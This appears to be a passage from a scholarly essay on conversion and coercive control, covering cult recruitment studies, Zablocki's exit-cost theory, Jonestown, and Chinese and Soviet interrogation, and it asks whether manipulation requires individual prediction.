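Fifteen years before Galanter's study, the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) described a similar pattern in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They studied a small religious group on the American West Coast, which they disguised under the name "Divine Precepts". The group was the early Unification Church (Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). They observed it from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time it had 21 converts.

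Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for becoming a fully committed member. The person had to have felt acute strain for a long time, see problems in religious terms, and think of himself as a religious seeker. He had to meet the group at a turning point, such as dropping out of college or losing a job. He then had to become attached to at least one member, have no outside attachment strong enough to hold him back, and spend time with members every day. Lofland and Stark pictured the conditions as a funnel, with fewer people left after each one.

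Recruits usually grew attached to members before they accepted the beliefs. Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The missionary who brought the religion to America, whom they call Miss Lee, had lived in the founder's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, though she could not yet accept his message intellectually. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics, had turned his life over to Miss Lee for weeks while still working through his objections. Her first American convert was a housewife called Bertha, followed by two of Bertha's neighbours, the husband of one of them, and the husband's workmate.

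One recently married student at the local university came to believe in the message as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee. His wife tried to accept it too, but she was embarrassed at the meetings. One night he rushed in before prayers and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought the message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it. He is a single case, but he left a group he believed in because of someone outside it, as Galanter's late dropouts seem to have done.

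Lofland and Stark also distinguished people who professed the beliefs from people who worked for the cause, and thought daily company turned the first into the second. Bertha and her friends had verbally agreed with Miss Lee months before they did much about it. They became full-time workers after Miss Lee moved into one couple's house, a few dozen yards from the others. This suggests that company mattered, because the same people behaved differently once their company changed, though they professed the same beliefs. Another woman held out for 11 months before she agreed to move into the group's communal home, and within two months she was completely dedicated. We can't tell whether the move changed her or she moved because she was already changing.

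The Divine Precepts recruited mainly by sending members to religious gatherings, where they posed as seekers. They met many likely prospects this way but learned little about any one person, and the group did little to seek out people whose minds it understood. Lofland and Stark thought the group had few other advantages over rivals competing for likely prospects, and its members were simply there to make their case and make friends.

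All the available data on the 21 converts fitted the seven conditions. But Lofland and Stark had developed the conditions from these same converts and had complete information on only 15 of them, so a fair test required a different group.

### What survived a second look

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model's conditions for conversion on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow had spent a year and a half in its American branch as a nominal convert. He and Phillips also randomly sampled 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, of which 330 contained enough information to compare members' earlier outlook, turning points and recruitment.

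Converts described troubled lives before they joined, with about three problems each on average. But surveys of ordinary Americans found many troubles too. In 1957, about 41% of adults reported marital problems and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Snow and Phillips argued that without a control group, nobody could say that strain led people to convert. Some converts came to see their earlier lives as miserable only after they had joined. One man said he had thought he was pretty cool at the time, but realised through chanting that he had been a total loser. Interviews with converts may therefore reveal more about what they learned in the movement than about why they joined it.

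Fewer than a quarter of the converts had previously seen their problems in religious terms or been religious seekers. Turning points were hard to interpret because almost any moment can look like one in retrospect. The evidence supported only two of the seven conditions, attachment to members and intensive contact with them.

The condition about outside ties did not hold, which matters for any theory that treats isolation as central to milieu control. Friends or relatives had recruited 82% of the converts. Members often got on better with their families after joining, because the movement taught them to blame themselves for their troubles, and it encouraged them to cultivate outside friendships as a source of recruits. Snow and Phillips suggested that Nichiren Shoshu differed from the Unification Church because its members lived in their own homes and the movement had worked hard to look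 respectable.

This also makes sense of Galanter's result. A husband or sister is a serious obstacle to a religion that wants its members to move out and give up their jobs, but much less of an obstacle to one that wants them to chant at home and attend evening meetings. If so, people can change their beliefs without losing their friends, and a group has to weaken outside ties mainly when it demands a life those friends would object to.

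Snow and Phillips used testimonies that the movement had chosen to print, mostly by committed members. The sample includes nobody who attended a meeting and decided not to join. The 82% figure therefore describes how converts met the movement, but can't be used to estimate how many friends and relatives said no.

The two surviving conditions have turned up repeatedly. Rudy and Greil (1984) compared ten case studies of conversion in different kinds of groups and judged that only attachment to members and intensive interaction with them seemed indispensable. But making friends in a close-knit group and spending time with them is part of what we mean by joining it, so it would be odd to find a committed member who had done neither. Even if both conditions are necessary, they aren't enough. Galanter's late dropouts went home even though they had continued with the workshops after the first two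 days and felt as close to the group as the joiners did.

### Any hundred members, or one in particular

A movement that wants new members and doesn't mind who they are can do well with a method that fails with nine guests out of ten. If each guest has a 10% chance of joining, independently of the others, 1,000 guests will produce between about 80 and 120 joiners about 95% of the time. The leaders can plan housing and fund-raising on that basis.

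Selection also raises the recruitment rate at the later workshops. In Galanter's sample, about 9% of the original guests joined, compared with about 30% of those who stayed beyond the first two days.

Recruiting one particular guest is much harder. Even if every guest has a 10% chance of joining each weekend, it would take 22 weekends to reach a 90% chance of recruiting that guest, assuming the guest kept accepting the invitation and was as open to persuasion on the last weekend as on the first. If the chances are unequal, most guests may never join, however many weekends they attend. The guest must also stay, and only about four guests in 100 were still members after two years.

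These results are strong evidence against the claim that milieu control works reliably on a given person, at least when that person is free to leave, but not against the weaker claim that a group can steer some people without predicting them individually. If Galanter's finding is sound, a recruiter could improve his odds by asking guests who was expecting them at home, mostly because the answers would help him choose different guests.

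Deprogrammers targeted a specific member. They held him captive and could learn about him beforehand from his parents, who sometimes paid tens of thousands of dollars. Barker reports that deprogrammed members frequently returned to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents. She opposed the practice and gives no failure rate, and some members did renounce their groups. But most people in her study who joined the Unification Church left within two years without being kidnapped, so deprogrammers who took credit for every renunciation were counting some members who would soon have left anyway.

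## Exit costs: why members stay

About 4% of Barker's workshop guests were still full-time members of the Unification Church two years later. Benjamin Zablocki thought the concept of brainwashing was most useful for explaining people like these. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he proposed using it to study why members find it hard to leave a religious movement, though he considered brainwashing only one of several possible reasons. In 2001 he turned the proposal into a formal theory with eight definitions and twelve hypotheses.

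Zablocki asked how some followers of a charismatic leader come to obey him in everything. None of the hypotheses is about recruitment, because he assumed that such a leader can always find followers in a large modern society. In his view, cults attract people with charm and only sometimes use brainwashing to keep them, whereas the Chinese Communists took people by force and kept them by brainwashing. Barker's 90% don't contradict his theory, because guests who went home after the weekend never went through the process he was describing. But the theory therefore can't explain how a stranger becomes a member.

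### What it would take to make someone leave

Zablocki defined exit costs as the subjective costs felt by a person thinking of leaving a group. He proposed measuring them by how large a bribe it would take to get her to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. If a member asks for $10,000 one year and $100,000 the next, her exit costs have risen. Zablocki admitted that most exit costs in cults are emotional or spiritual and hard to express in dollars, but he thought a questionnaire could measure them, as questionnaires already do for self-esteem.

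The bribe combines several things that are worth keeping apart:

bribe = value of life inside − value of life outside + losses suffered in leaving

All three amounts are the member's own estimates. A contented nun would ask for a large bribe to leave because she likes her life, but a nun who hates the convent might ask for just as much because she has no money, knows nobody outside and fears hell. A group can raise the amount members would ask for by treating them well, as a good employer does, or by making the outside look worse and departure more painful. Only the second approach resembles a trap, so a researcher would have to ask members what the money would make up for. Researchers could ask the same question of an employee, a wife or someone attached to an AI companion.

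High exit costs give leaders power over members by making the threat of expulsion more serious. Suppose three members would need bribes of $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000 to leave, and anyone who refuses an order is expelled. If the leaders demand something that each member would pay $3,000 to avoid, all three obey. If they demand something each would pay $50,000 to avoid, the first two leave and only the third obeys. If the group first raises everyone's exit costs by $50,000, all three obey the harsher order.

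The members in this invented example still differ as much as before, but their differences no longer affect what they do, so the leaders don't need to tell them apart. The leaders can also raise their demands gradually, watching for departures as feedback, and each departure leaves a more tightly bound group.

This explains obedience only while someone is watching, because a member who disobeys in secret doesn't risk expulsion. Zablocki wanted to explain obedience that continues without supervision and against the member's own interests. He called a person who obeys in this way a "deployable agent", a term he borrowed from the sociologist Philip Selznick. His examples of what such a person might do range from ironing to murder.

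He thought two states of mind produced deployable agents. One is hyper credulity, a settled readiness to accept whatever the leader currently teaches. The other is relational enmeshment, in which a person's self-esteem depends on belonging to the group. An enmeshed member has few ties outside the group, is reluctant to loosen any tie inside it, and feels much the same about all fellow members. Because of this last feature, losing one particular friend would not set the member free.

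### Zablocki's three phases

In the stripping phase, the group attacks a member's earlier convictions and relationships by associating them with guilt, evil or confusion. By the end she craves new ones and depends on the group to supply them. In the identification phase, she imitates the convictions of the people around her and gets used to a cycle of emotional arousal and comfort. She now relies on the group but can still imagine living without it. In the phase of symbolic death and rebirth, her beliefs and attachments begin to support each other. She takes pride in the beliefs as her own, and her commitment no longer depends directly on hoping for affection or fearing separation.

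Zablocki expected every such programme to alternate between harshness and leniency and to demand one confession after another. Its phases resemble Schein's unfreezing, changing and refreezing, and would be just as easy to fit to a member's story afterwards. Zablocki reduced this risk by defining brainwashing as what the group does, whether or not it succeeds, so a researcher could establish that a group had run the programme without yet knowing what became of its members.

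He also predicted when groups would run the programme. Watching people is expensive, especially if they travel alone, and deployable agents need less watching. The programme is worth running only if it saves more on surveillance than it costs. On this reasoning, a movement that sends members to raise money in distant cities has more to gain from it than one whose members all work on the same farm.

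Some of the predictions could clearly turn out to be false. If members obeyed uncritically only while the programme was under way, Zablocki's claim about deployability would be false for that group. He also suggested distinguishing uncritical obedience from sincere agreement by watching who changes first when the doctrine changes. If leader and follower think alike, either may change first, but an uncritical follower will always change just after the leader. This is a good test, though it would also pick out people who follow their party's line on subjects they know little about.

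### How leaving becomes more expensive

Milieu control can raise exit costs in more ordinary ways than a symbolic rebirth. Suppose a 24-year-old woman moves into a group's house and stays for five years.

1. Her outside friendships lapse. The timetable fills her evenings, so she misses birthdays and forgets to ring back, and after a year her friends have stopped inviting her. Nobody had to forbid her to see them.
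2. Her money and work pass to the group. She hands over her savings, leaves her job and works for the movement in return for food and a bed. To leave, she would now need a deposit for a flat and an explanation for the gap in her working life.
3. The group becomes the only judge of her worth. Everyone whose opinion she cares about is a member, so if she left she would lose the respect of all of them on the same day.
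4. Leaders describe leaving as ruin. They call former members traitors, or tell stories of their misery, and she knows no former members who could show her otherwise.

Newcombe, in *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups*, gives similar reasons why some people never leave. They may have cut off their friends, given away their assets and come to depend on the group for work and housing. Newcombe adds that some don't know which organisations could help them, and that years of hostility towards "the system" can make them distrust the ones they do know. Leaving is also humiliating, because it means admitting they were wrong about a major decision. The humiliation probably grows with time, since it is harder to call five years a mistake than one weekend.

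The group can give every member the same timetable, rule about savings and stories about traitors without predicting how each one will react. These make it harder to leave, but how much harder depends on the member's circumstances. For example, a devoted sister with a spare room could offset much of the added difficulty.

A rise in exit costs doesn't prove that anyone intended it. A woman who emigrates for her husband's job may lose touch with her friends, give up her own career and find after ten years that she can't afford to go home. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes exit costs as investments and sacrifices that accumulate over a "cult career" but people can overcome.

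### Anthony's objections and Zablocki's replies

Dick Anthony attacked the theory in a 103-page chapter, printed directly after Zablocki's own in a book Zablocki co-edited. Zablocki divided Anthony's chapter into 98 propositions and asked whether each one disputed his theory, was relevant to it and was correct. He found that none met all three criteria. This result is weak evidence because he was judging criticism of his own work, but some of his replies are good.

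Anthony's main complaint was that the theory covertly brings back the idea that cults destroy their members' free will. Zablocki counted about a third of the propositions as versions of this charge. He replied that he used "free" as economists do, to mean that no social costs stand in the way of a choice. He compared cult members with battered wives who stay because they imagine leaving would be worse for them than it really would be. Some of these women overcome their fear and leave, so high exit costs can't mean that a person has lost her will.

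This answers the objection to the theory as Zablocki stated it in 2001, but Anthony had better grounds for objecting to Zablocki's earlier writing. He quoted a passage in which Zablocki compared the brainwashed convert to a drug addict and wrote that the convert was "unable" to leave. Zablocki protested that Anthony was confusing "unable to leave" with finding it very difficult, but the passage suggests that Zablocki had sometimes failed to separate the two himself.

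Zablocki conceded more to Anthony's complaint that he ignored what members bring with them. He had written that "many different kinds of people can, with enough effort, be brainwashed", but he pointed out that this did not mean everyone, and said his own observations suggested that some people are immune. He also thought the effort required varied from person to person. These concessions make the theory more believable, but they mean it can't be used to claim that brainwashing would work reliably on a particular person.

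The most damaging objection came from Anthony, who argued that a minimum test would be to show that members of totalist groups leave less often than members of other new religions, preferably with evidence that those who stayed had wanted to leave. He noted that Zablocki acknowledged having no evidence of lower turnover. Zablocki replied that turnover is the wrong measure because many organisations lose most of their recruits but keep a stable and highly committed core. He proposed instead measuring each member's exit costs before and after the programme.

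He was right that the turnover of a whole group can hide what happens to its core. But his own design has a similar problem, because members whose exit costs fall are likely to leave before the second questionnaire. Even if exit costs only drifted at random, they would seem to have risen among the members who remained. Exit costs may also rise with time in any group, as people make friends there and lose touch with people outside it, so Anthony was right to ask for a comparison, although he chose a crude one. The researcher would need to trace the people who left and compare members who went through the programme with others who had belonged for just as long without it.

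### Where the dispute stands

Kent and Lindquist concluded in 2019 that the two sides in the dispute over whose testimony to trust still had no agreed standards for deciding who was right. The dispute matters especially for exit costs, because former members know the most about leaving.

Zablocki tested part of this in 1996. He compared 176 believers and 105 former members of new religious communities with 109 members of non-religious communes, and found that the former members' answers were no less consistent than those of the other two groups. This is some evidence that they weren't making up their stories as they went along, although a person can also be consistently wrong, especially after telling the same story many times.

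Stephen Kent applied the concept of brainwashing to the Rehabilitation Project Force, a programme run by the Church of Scientology, and argued that its purpose was to retain members. His criteria for a brainwashing programme included forcible confinement, degradation, forced confessions and intense study of doctrine. The sociologist Lorne Dawson criticised his use of former members as sources and accused him of prejudice, but did little to dispute the reported facts. Kent answered that he had used nine kinds of sources and that none of the former members he interviewed had been deprogrammed. Kent and Lindquist treat this exchange as a case of ideology getting in the way of evidence. They may be right, but Kent was a party to the dispute.

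People on both sides of the wider argument had personal stakes in it. Kent and Lindquist report that Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, while Janja Lalich and Alexandra Stein, who both defend the concept of brainwashing, had each spent years in a political cult. Lalich calls a member's situation "bounded choice", because the member still chooses, but within narrow limits set by the group. This is close to Zablocki's position.

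Barker also moved some way towards this view. After interviewing a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber, she wrote that social pressures had arguably controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". She had earlier used nearly the same words to deny that the Unification Church had such power. Kent and Lindquist suggest that remarks like this may more or less settle the argument about free will. Barker, the best-known sceptic, had by then accepted that such control could occur, though one case can't show how often it does.

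Agreeing that severe constraint is possible does not test Zablocki's specific predictions. Kent and Lindquist recommended measuring how restrictive a programme is separately from its effects on the people in it. For exit costs, researchers would record the rules on money, housing and outside contact, then find out how members' reasons for staying change.

### Jonestown

Jim Jones's movement, the People's Temple, had been losing its doubters long before it moved to Guyana. In the 1960s Jones said he had foreseen a nuclear attack on Indianapolis, and about 140 people followed him to California. Those who didn't believe his prophecies stayed behind. In 1977, nearly a thousand members moved to Jonestown within eight months. The adults there were therefore a highly selected group, although their children had not chosen to come.

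Zablocki distinguished internal costs of leaving, such as guilt, from external ones. At Jonestown, the external costs were very high. The settlement lay in dense jungle, six miles from the village of Port Kaituma, itself a day's journey by boat from the capital. Residents handed over their passports and money. A committee read their outgoing letters, and Jones told them the news. Anyone who asked to leave risked being heavily sedated.

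The residents also practised dying. They said they were willing to die for the cause, and at some drills they drank small cups of what they had been told was poison. Jones could see who obeyed, so he didn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. The drills also made the real event harder to recognise, and some people may have drunk on the last day believing it was another test of loyalty.

A visit by Congressman Leo Ryan of California briefly made it easier to leave Jonestown. He arrived on 17 November 1978 with reporters and members' relatives. *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1979) reports that about 900 residents gave him a standing ovation when he said that Jonestown was the best thing that had ever happened to many of them. That evening, one resident secretly passed a reporter a note asking to leave.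 By the next afternoon, about 15 had asked to go, and one family had split over whether to leave.

The fifteen members who asked to leave Jonestown with Congressman Leo Ryan were under 2% of the residents, but more must have wanted to go. Asking was dangerous, and some would have had to leave a husband or child behind. Jones had always described leaving as disastrous, and his followers made it so. One member attacked Ryan with a knife before he left, and at the airstrip Temple gunmen killed him, three journalists and one of the departing members.

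The poisoning in Jonestown began at about the same time. *How many people died on November 18?*, published by San Diego State University's Jonestown archive, counts 918 deaths in Guyana that day, 909 of them in Jonestown. Cyanide killed 907 people there, and gunshots killed the other two, Jones and a member called Annie Moore. This count doesn't support Barker's 1986 claim that several residents had been shot while trying to escape into the jungle.

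The dead included 304 people under 18. Young children could not consent to die, so we should regard their deaths as killings, even where a parent gave them the poison. It is much harder to say how many of the adults obeyed and how many were forced. The Guyanese state pathologist, Leslie Mootoo, reported injection marks on about 70 of the roughly 200 bodies he examined, but his figures varied between accounts and the samples he took were lost. Someone may have held those people down, or some may have preferred a needle to drinking the poison.

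Dieckman estimates in *Murder vs. Suicide* that at most about 75 people truly killed themselves. He counts everyone aged 65 or over as a murder victim, along with half of the younger adults, on the assumption that they believed Jones's warnings of torture and massacre. He then applies the proportion of injections to the remainder and halves what is left. Most of these steps are guesses. But he is right that a person who thinks she will be shot anyway has very little choice, and that parents who had just watched their children die may not have wanted to outlive them.

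Members also obeyed in ways that the injections can't explain. They prepared the poison, handed it out and gave it to their own children. When a resident called Christine Miller argued that the children should live, other members shouted her down. Members were helping to control one another, as Chinese prisoners had done with their cellmates.

Only seven of the people in Jonestown during the poisoning survived, so the outcome was nearly certain for any given resident, and Jones didn't need a model of each one to achieve it. But his means included armed guards, injections and miles of jungle, and about a third of the victims were minors. Jonestown therefore shows that a closed settlement can be made to destroy itself, but not that milieu control alone could have done it.

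### Most members leave

Leaving high-demand groups is usually "frequent and normal", as Newcombe puts it, and Jonestown was an exception. Joining such a group therefore doesn't generally mean staying for life, though some members may still lose a great deal by leaving.

Suppose a group recruits 100 people a year, 80 of them leave within their first year, and 5% of those remaining leave in each later year. After ten years, 1,000 people have joined and about 840 have left. Yet a member who has stayed a year has a 95% chance of staying another. Critics who point to the 840 departures and former members who remember how hard it was to leave could both be describing this group accurately.

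Selection alone could produce these figures, without any rise in exit costs. One test would be to offer long-standing members a room and a few months' rent. If members then left, exit costs had been keeping at least some of them in the group. Newcombe says that many people find it easier to leave with a companion, or if a friend or relative will take them in. This suggests that exit costs do keep some members in, though Newcombe gives no figures.

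Some members drift away over years. Others leave after seeing abuse or hypocrisy, or when the group asks them to take part in something they think is wrong. That last reason fits the example of the three members, who obeyed until obeying an order was worse for them than leaving. Leaders who don't know their members' limits will therefore sometimes discover those limits only when people leave.

Barker found that a large majority of the first Unification children have left, which suggests that exit costs are not only a matter of having everyone you love inside the group. If they were, children raised in a movement should be the least likely to leave. These children had never given up a career to join, and they could leave without admitting a mistake. They also had no earlier adult identity for the group to strip away, so their leaving is little evidence for or against Zablocki's three phases.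 How much they lose must depend heavily on their parents, since a daughter who can still come home for dinner loses far less by leaving than one whose parents will never speak to her again.

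## What coercive groups knew about each member

The argument that reliable manipulation doesn't need prediction has a second premise, that the people who used milieu control lacked accurate models of the individuals they controlled. This premise looks hard to defend in the case of Chinese prisons, where officials collected each prisoner's life story, made him rewrite it for years, and relied on his cellmates to watch him between rewrites.

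Whether this counts against the premise depends on how the officials used the information. Suppose an interrogator reads in a prisoner's autobiography that the man adores his daughter. The interrogator might predict that this prisoner, unlike the one in the next cell, will respond better to a promised letter from home than to a week without sleep. That prediction requires a model of the individual. He might instead happen to mention the daughter, see the man's face change and mention her again, which is feedback. Or he might threaten that the police will arrest her, which requires only one fact about the prisoner and the general knowledge that parents protect their children.

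### Confession as a source of information

Lifton thought the leaders of a totalist setting wanted to be engineers of the human soul, and so first had to bring it "under full observational control". One resulting policy, which he called total exposure, was that the organisation should know everything possible about each person's experiences, thoughts and passions, especially the discreditable ones. Keeping a memory or fantasy to oneself became immoral.

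Chinese officials collected life stories on a huge scale. Schein and colleagues report that people in discussion groups across the country had to write autobiographies beginning at age seven. Writing them also got people used to revealing their innermost thoughts. Lifton explained in WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing* that imprisoned missionaries had to describe their whole time in China, which could mean 30 or 40 years.

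The case of Dr Vincent, the French physician, shows how this information could be turned into a confession to espionage. Vincent had told an acquaintance, who was friendly with an American military attaché, the price of shoes and complained that he couldn't buy petrol for his car. In his confession, these remarks became economic intelligence, and then part of an espionage mission. He rewrote the confession many times. After more than a year, a judge reduced it to eight "crimes", all with some connection to real events. In his third year, Vincent wrote an even shorter and more convincing version.

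A file like this showed the captors how well a man had learned their words, but it was a poor basis for predicting what he would do because he used those words to describe himself. Vincent told Lifton that his captors also kept a record of what he said in the cell's discussions. They told him he was resisting if he contributed nothing for a week, and they counted five or six confessed "problems" as progress. Three times he objected to something in the confession, and each time they put his chains back on for two or three days. They were reacting to what he had just done, and they could have applied the same rules to anyone.

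Hu, one of Lifton's Chinese subjects, spent six months at a revolutionary university, where a student's eagerness to reveal himself seemed to matter more than what he revealed. Groups challenged one another to confess more fully, and students competed to give the most lurid confessions. This rewarded exaggeration, so officials who mainly wanted to understand their students should have discouraged it. Lifton thought that once confession became a performance, people could also use it to avoid the subjects they felt guiltiest about.

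Confessions were more useful for making threats. In the friendly first days, Hu's fellow students talked freely about their past and present attitudes, and a few weeks later others used what they had said against them. Hu also watched a crowd of about 3,000 denounce a student considered hopelessly backward. A cadre, or party official, later hinted that the same could happen to Hu.

At two other mass meetings, students with particularly bad pasts made dramatic confessions and thanked the government for its help. The other students' misdeeds then seemed mild enough to admit. The meetings put pressure on thousands of students at once, and the cadres didn't need to know which of them were hiding something.

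### Members who report on one another

According to *Extreme Influence*, when a group controls communication successfully, the community becomes "a spy system of the whole, upon the whole". Members have to report their own critical thoughts and their friends' doubts, and leaders may punish anyone who fails to report a friend. Leaders respond to a doubter with punishment or more indoctrination, which some groups call therapy. They can do this without predicting anything. The system can work even if nobody reads the reports, because a member who expects his neighbour to inform on him will keep his doubts to himself.

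Hu led one of the study groups. He and nine other leaders met a cadre at least once a day to describe each student's attitude and progress. After a few weeks the cadre became less interested in Marxist theory and wanted more detailed analyses of the students' behavior. The authorities also moved students between groups to make the best use of the most zealous ones. They presumably guessed where a zealous student would have the most effect, so they probably did some forecasting.

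The reports were not very good. Hu hated informing, so he said as little as he could and tried not to harm anyone. Information also leaked back to the people under observation. A member of the Communist Youth Corps who liked Hu warned him that cadres had been discussing his case critically, so Hu started putting on a better show of reform, which the cadres then observed.

The cadres tried an approach designed for Hu. They correctly sensed that he was holding something back, so they told him he was a man of great promise and described other individualistic young men who had reformed and become high-ranking officials. The approach failed, though it seems a sensible way to treat a talented student with a good political record. Hu became more hostile but hid it, and he worried that he might reveal it by talking in his sleep. He believed that the cadres still thought he could become an effective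 Communist worker. If he was right, they had misjudged him badly, because he later left for Hong Kong and told Lifton how much he had hated the system.

Cellmates probably knew a prisoner better than any cadre knew Hu. Schein and colleagues thought a cellmate was often best placed to judge when a prisoner was ready to be influenced, which of his strengths and weaknesses offered leverage, and how to talk to him. If so, the people in a Chinese prison who understood a prisoner best were the five to eight who typically shared the cell, and they may never have written down what they knew. This is a good reason to doubt the second premise, even though the official files contained few signs of forecasting.

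But the same researchers concluded that it was "exceedingly difficult to predict" which prisoners would change. The only thing that consistently set apart those who did was an experience in prison rather than a trait they brought with them. More reformed cellmates had put them through intense "struggle" sessions, in which the prisoner sat in the middle of the cell while the others formed a circle around him and shouted denunciations.

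With so few interviews, the researchers could easily have missed a trait that mattered. They were also trying to explain who changed, which is a different problem from deciding what to say to a particular man the next day. A cellmate might be quite good at deciding what to say even if he had no idea why some men changed and others didn't.

The Unification Church gathered information more gently, through the companion it assigned to a guest. At Camp K, members who praised Galanti's dancing were mostly reacting to what she had told them and done. Her companion, John, was apparently predicting how she would respond when he stressed how alike they were, and his approach was the one that failed.

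### What everyone received

Organizers could run much of the day without knowing anything about individual members. At Hu's university, each course began with a single lecture. The first lasted more than five hours, and a thousand students took notes and asked no questions. Small groups then discussed the material nearly all day, every day, until the next lecture. Schein and colleagues cite an official report of two weeks' work in one Chinese city, which claimed 270 group discussions with 25,000 participants, an average of more than 90 people per discussion. Even if the figures are inflated, nobody could have tailored meetings of that size to each person present.

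Even criticism of one person often followed a formula. If Vincent dropped a plate, his cellmates accused him of wasting the people's money, and if he took up too much room while asleep, they called it "imperialistic expansion". They needed to see what he did and know which accusation went with it. At the revolutionary university, where the students were Chinese, the usual charge was "individualism".

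Captors in Korea sorted prisoners into types. A British chaplain heard a Chinese officer describe four of them in a lecture in January 1952, and Schein and colleagues reprint the chaplain's account. The officer's types included men who were righteous and learning the truth, men who were basically good but wavering, and the worst, whom he called "absolute reactionaries". He was classifying men largely by how far they already cooperated, and he told them so while warning that the camp's lenient policy had limits.

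A recruiter who sorted newcomers by temperament, approaching the timid one way and the proud another, would be using a crude model of each individual. The clearest description of this method comes from Soviet prisons, which did not practise thought reform.

### Interrogators who planned for each prisoner

*Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination* (1956), by the American physicians Wolff and Hinkle, describes how the KGB, the Soviet security police, prepared for an interrogation. The officer in charge wrote a plan based on what he knew about the prisoner. It set out the methods he would use, the attitude he would take, the crimes he expected to establish and the prisoner's supposed motives. His superiors commented on the plan, and in some prisons he reviewed it with them after every session.

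The interrogator then adjusted his manner to the prisoner. He might be fierce with someone the file described as timid, and insulting to someone proud and sensitive. He would try suggestion on a suggestible man and bribery on a greedy one. If a prisoner tended to blame others, the interrogator might let him blame them and describe his own actions as harmless. These tactics all relied on forecasts about temperament, but an interrogator needed only facts to threaten a man's wife and children, or to threaten to expose an affair or an embezzlement.

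The interrogator also spent the first sessions going through the prisoner's entire life, partly to find weaknesses he could exploit. But Wolff and Hinkle thought perhaps the most important purpose was to uncover "crimes", such as having the wrong class background or knowing the wrong people. The review also gave the interrogator the names of possible accomplices and let him catch the prisoner in contradictions.

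Soviet interrogators had models of individual prisoners, so the second premise is false for them unless those models were inaccurate or made little difference. Wolff and Hinkle give some reasons to think so. The police taught trainees to "size up" a man from experience, by rules of thumb, and had contempt for academic psychology. The interrogation plan could change as the case developed. If an interrogator failed, his superiors might replace him.

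The harshest part of the treatment also hardly varied. Every prisoner went through a period of intense pressure, however cooperative he was, because the KGB assumed that nobody ever revealed everything voluntarily. Interrogators often spent longest hounding the men who talked freely. They didn't need much insight into character to use one common method, which was making the prisoner stand. After 18 to 24 hours his legs swelled badly, and Wolff and Hinkle thought that every man's circulation would eventually fail.

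The method they considered probably the most successful also varied little from prisoner to prisoner. When a prisoner seemed close to breaking down, the interrogator suddenly became friendly, offered tea and cigarettes, and asked about the prisoner's family. Nearly all prisoners took the chance to talk. The interrogator had to watch each prisoner to choose the right moment, but he could use the same trick on the next one. Vincent's captors had done something similar when they removed his chains and told him they only wanted to help.

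Some interrogation tactics that seem clever came from practical constraints rather than psychological theory. Interrogators reportedly began working at night because the early Soviet police were too busy during the day. They told a prisoner that it was up to him to name his crimes partly because they sometimes had too little evidence to name any themselves.

The show trials are a better test, because a defendant who changed his mind in public could embarrass the state. Interrogators persuaded veteran Bolsheviks to denounce themselves as a last service to the party. The appeal suited men who had spent their lives believing the party was always right, but an interrogator could use it on any of them without knowing much about him individually. Nikolai Krestinsky briefly retracted his confession in court in Moscow before reaffirming it. The Bulgarian Communist Traicho Kostov denounced his accusers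 and proclaimed his innocence.

According to Wolff and Hinkle, no trials were truly public after that. The Czechoslovak authorities recorded the trial of Rudolf Slánský and his colleagues in private and broadcast selected excerpts. They may have had other motives, but they would have had less need to edit the trial if they could reliably forecast a defendant's behaviour.

Wolff and Hinkle had no comparison group of similar prisoners who got only the routine, so this evidence doesn't show how much was added by fitting the approach to each prisoner. The Chinese case also isn't entirely separate from the Soviet one, because Soviet advisers helped set up China's police and its officers received similar training. Some Chinese interrogators may have planned for individual prisoners in the same way. But Wolff and Hinkle found that the Chinese had developed their methods of persuasion by trial and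 error, and they found no sign that psychologists had taken part.

### One controller and one victim

A man who controls his wife does so without a study group to denounce her, and usually without locking her in. The American sociologist Evan Stark popularized the term "coercive control" with his 2007 book of that name. He described men who isolate their partners, monitor them, control their money and make rules for everyday matters such as clothes, cooking and housework. These rules are often specific to one woman and one household, so controlling a partner is the hardest case for the claim that control doesn't need individual knowledge.

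Suppose a husband notices that his wife cancels lunch with her sister whenever he sulks. He sulks more often, and the lunches stop. So far he has only used feedback. Later she considers leaving, and he guesses that she would be too ashamed to go if he threatened to tell her employer about an old debt. He has never tried this before, so he has to predict her response from what he has learned about her. That knowledge is an individual model by the definition used here. After ten years of marriage, it is probably a better model than any prison official had of Vincent.

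The second premise is therefore probably false for many controlling partners, but it doesn't follow that they succeed because of their predictions. A husband who can predict his wife may also have all the money, share a home and children with her, and be stronger than she is. He can isolate, watch and frighten her with methods that men in other households use too. Understanding her well might add a great deal to his control or very little. To find out, we would need to know whether men who understood their partners well kept control more often than men who only followed the same crude routine, including cases where the woman left in the first few months.

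The partners who leave early are important because leaving them out can make a controlling man's predictions look better than they were. A man who predicts poorly might control one partner in five and lose the other four early on. Anyone who studied only the woman who stayed would see rules that closely matched her fears and habits, and might conclude that he had understood her from the start.

Even so, individual knowledge probably matters more when a controller works alone. The other prisoners in a Chinese cell provided company, criticism and a model to copy all day. The Soviet interrogator kept his prisoner isolated and relied more on a plan for that particular man. A controlling husband has neither cellmates nor a prison to help him. This pattern tentatively suggests that knowing someone well can partly make up for having less control over her surroundings, but the three settings differ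 in many other ways, including what the controller wanted. The KGB mostly wanted a usable statement and cared little what the prisoner believed afterwards.

A controlling marriage can't save the argument that reliable manipulation doesn't need prediction, because all three premises have to be true of the same case. It doesn't refute the argument either, because showing that individual knowledge is necessary would take evidence that controllers fail without it, and a controlling spouse has plenty of it.

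### Whose word we have for it

Nearly everything known about these practices comes from the people who went through them. They can describe what an official said and did, but they usually have to guess why. A prisoner who broke down when his interrogator mentioned his mother can't tell whether the interrogator had forecast this, noticed an earlier reaction or just been lucky. A good forecast might be especially hard for its target to notice because it would feel like kindness or coincidence, so former members' accounts could miss a lot of successful prediction.

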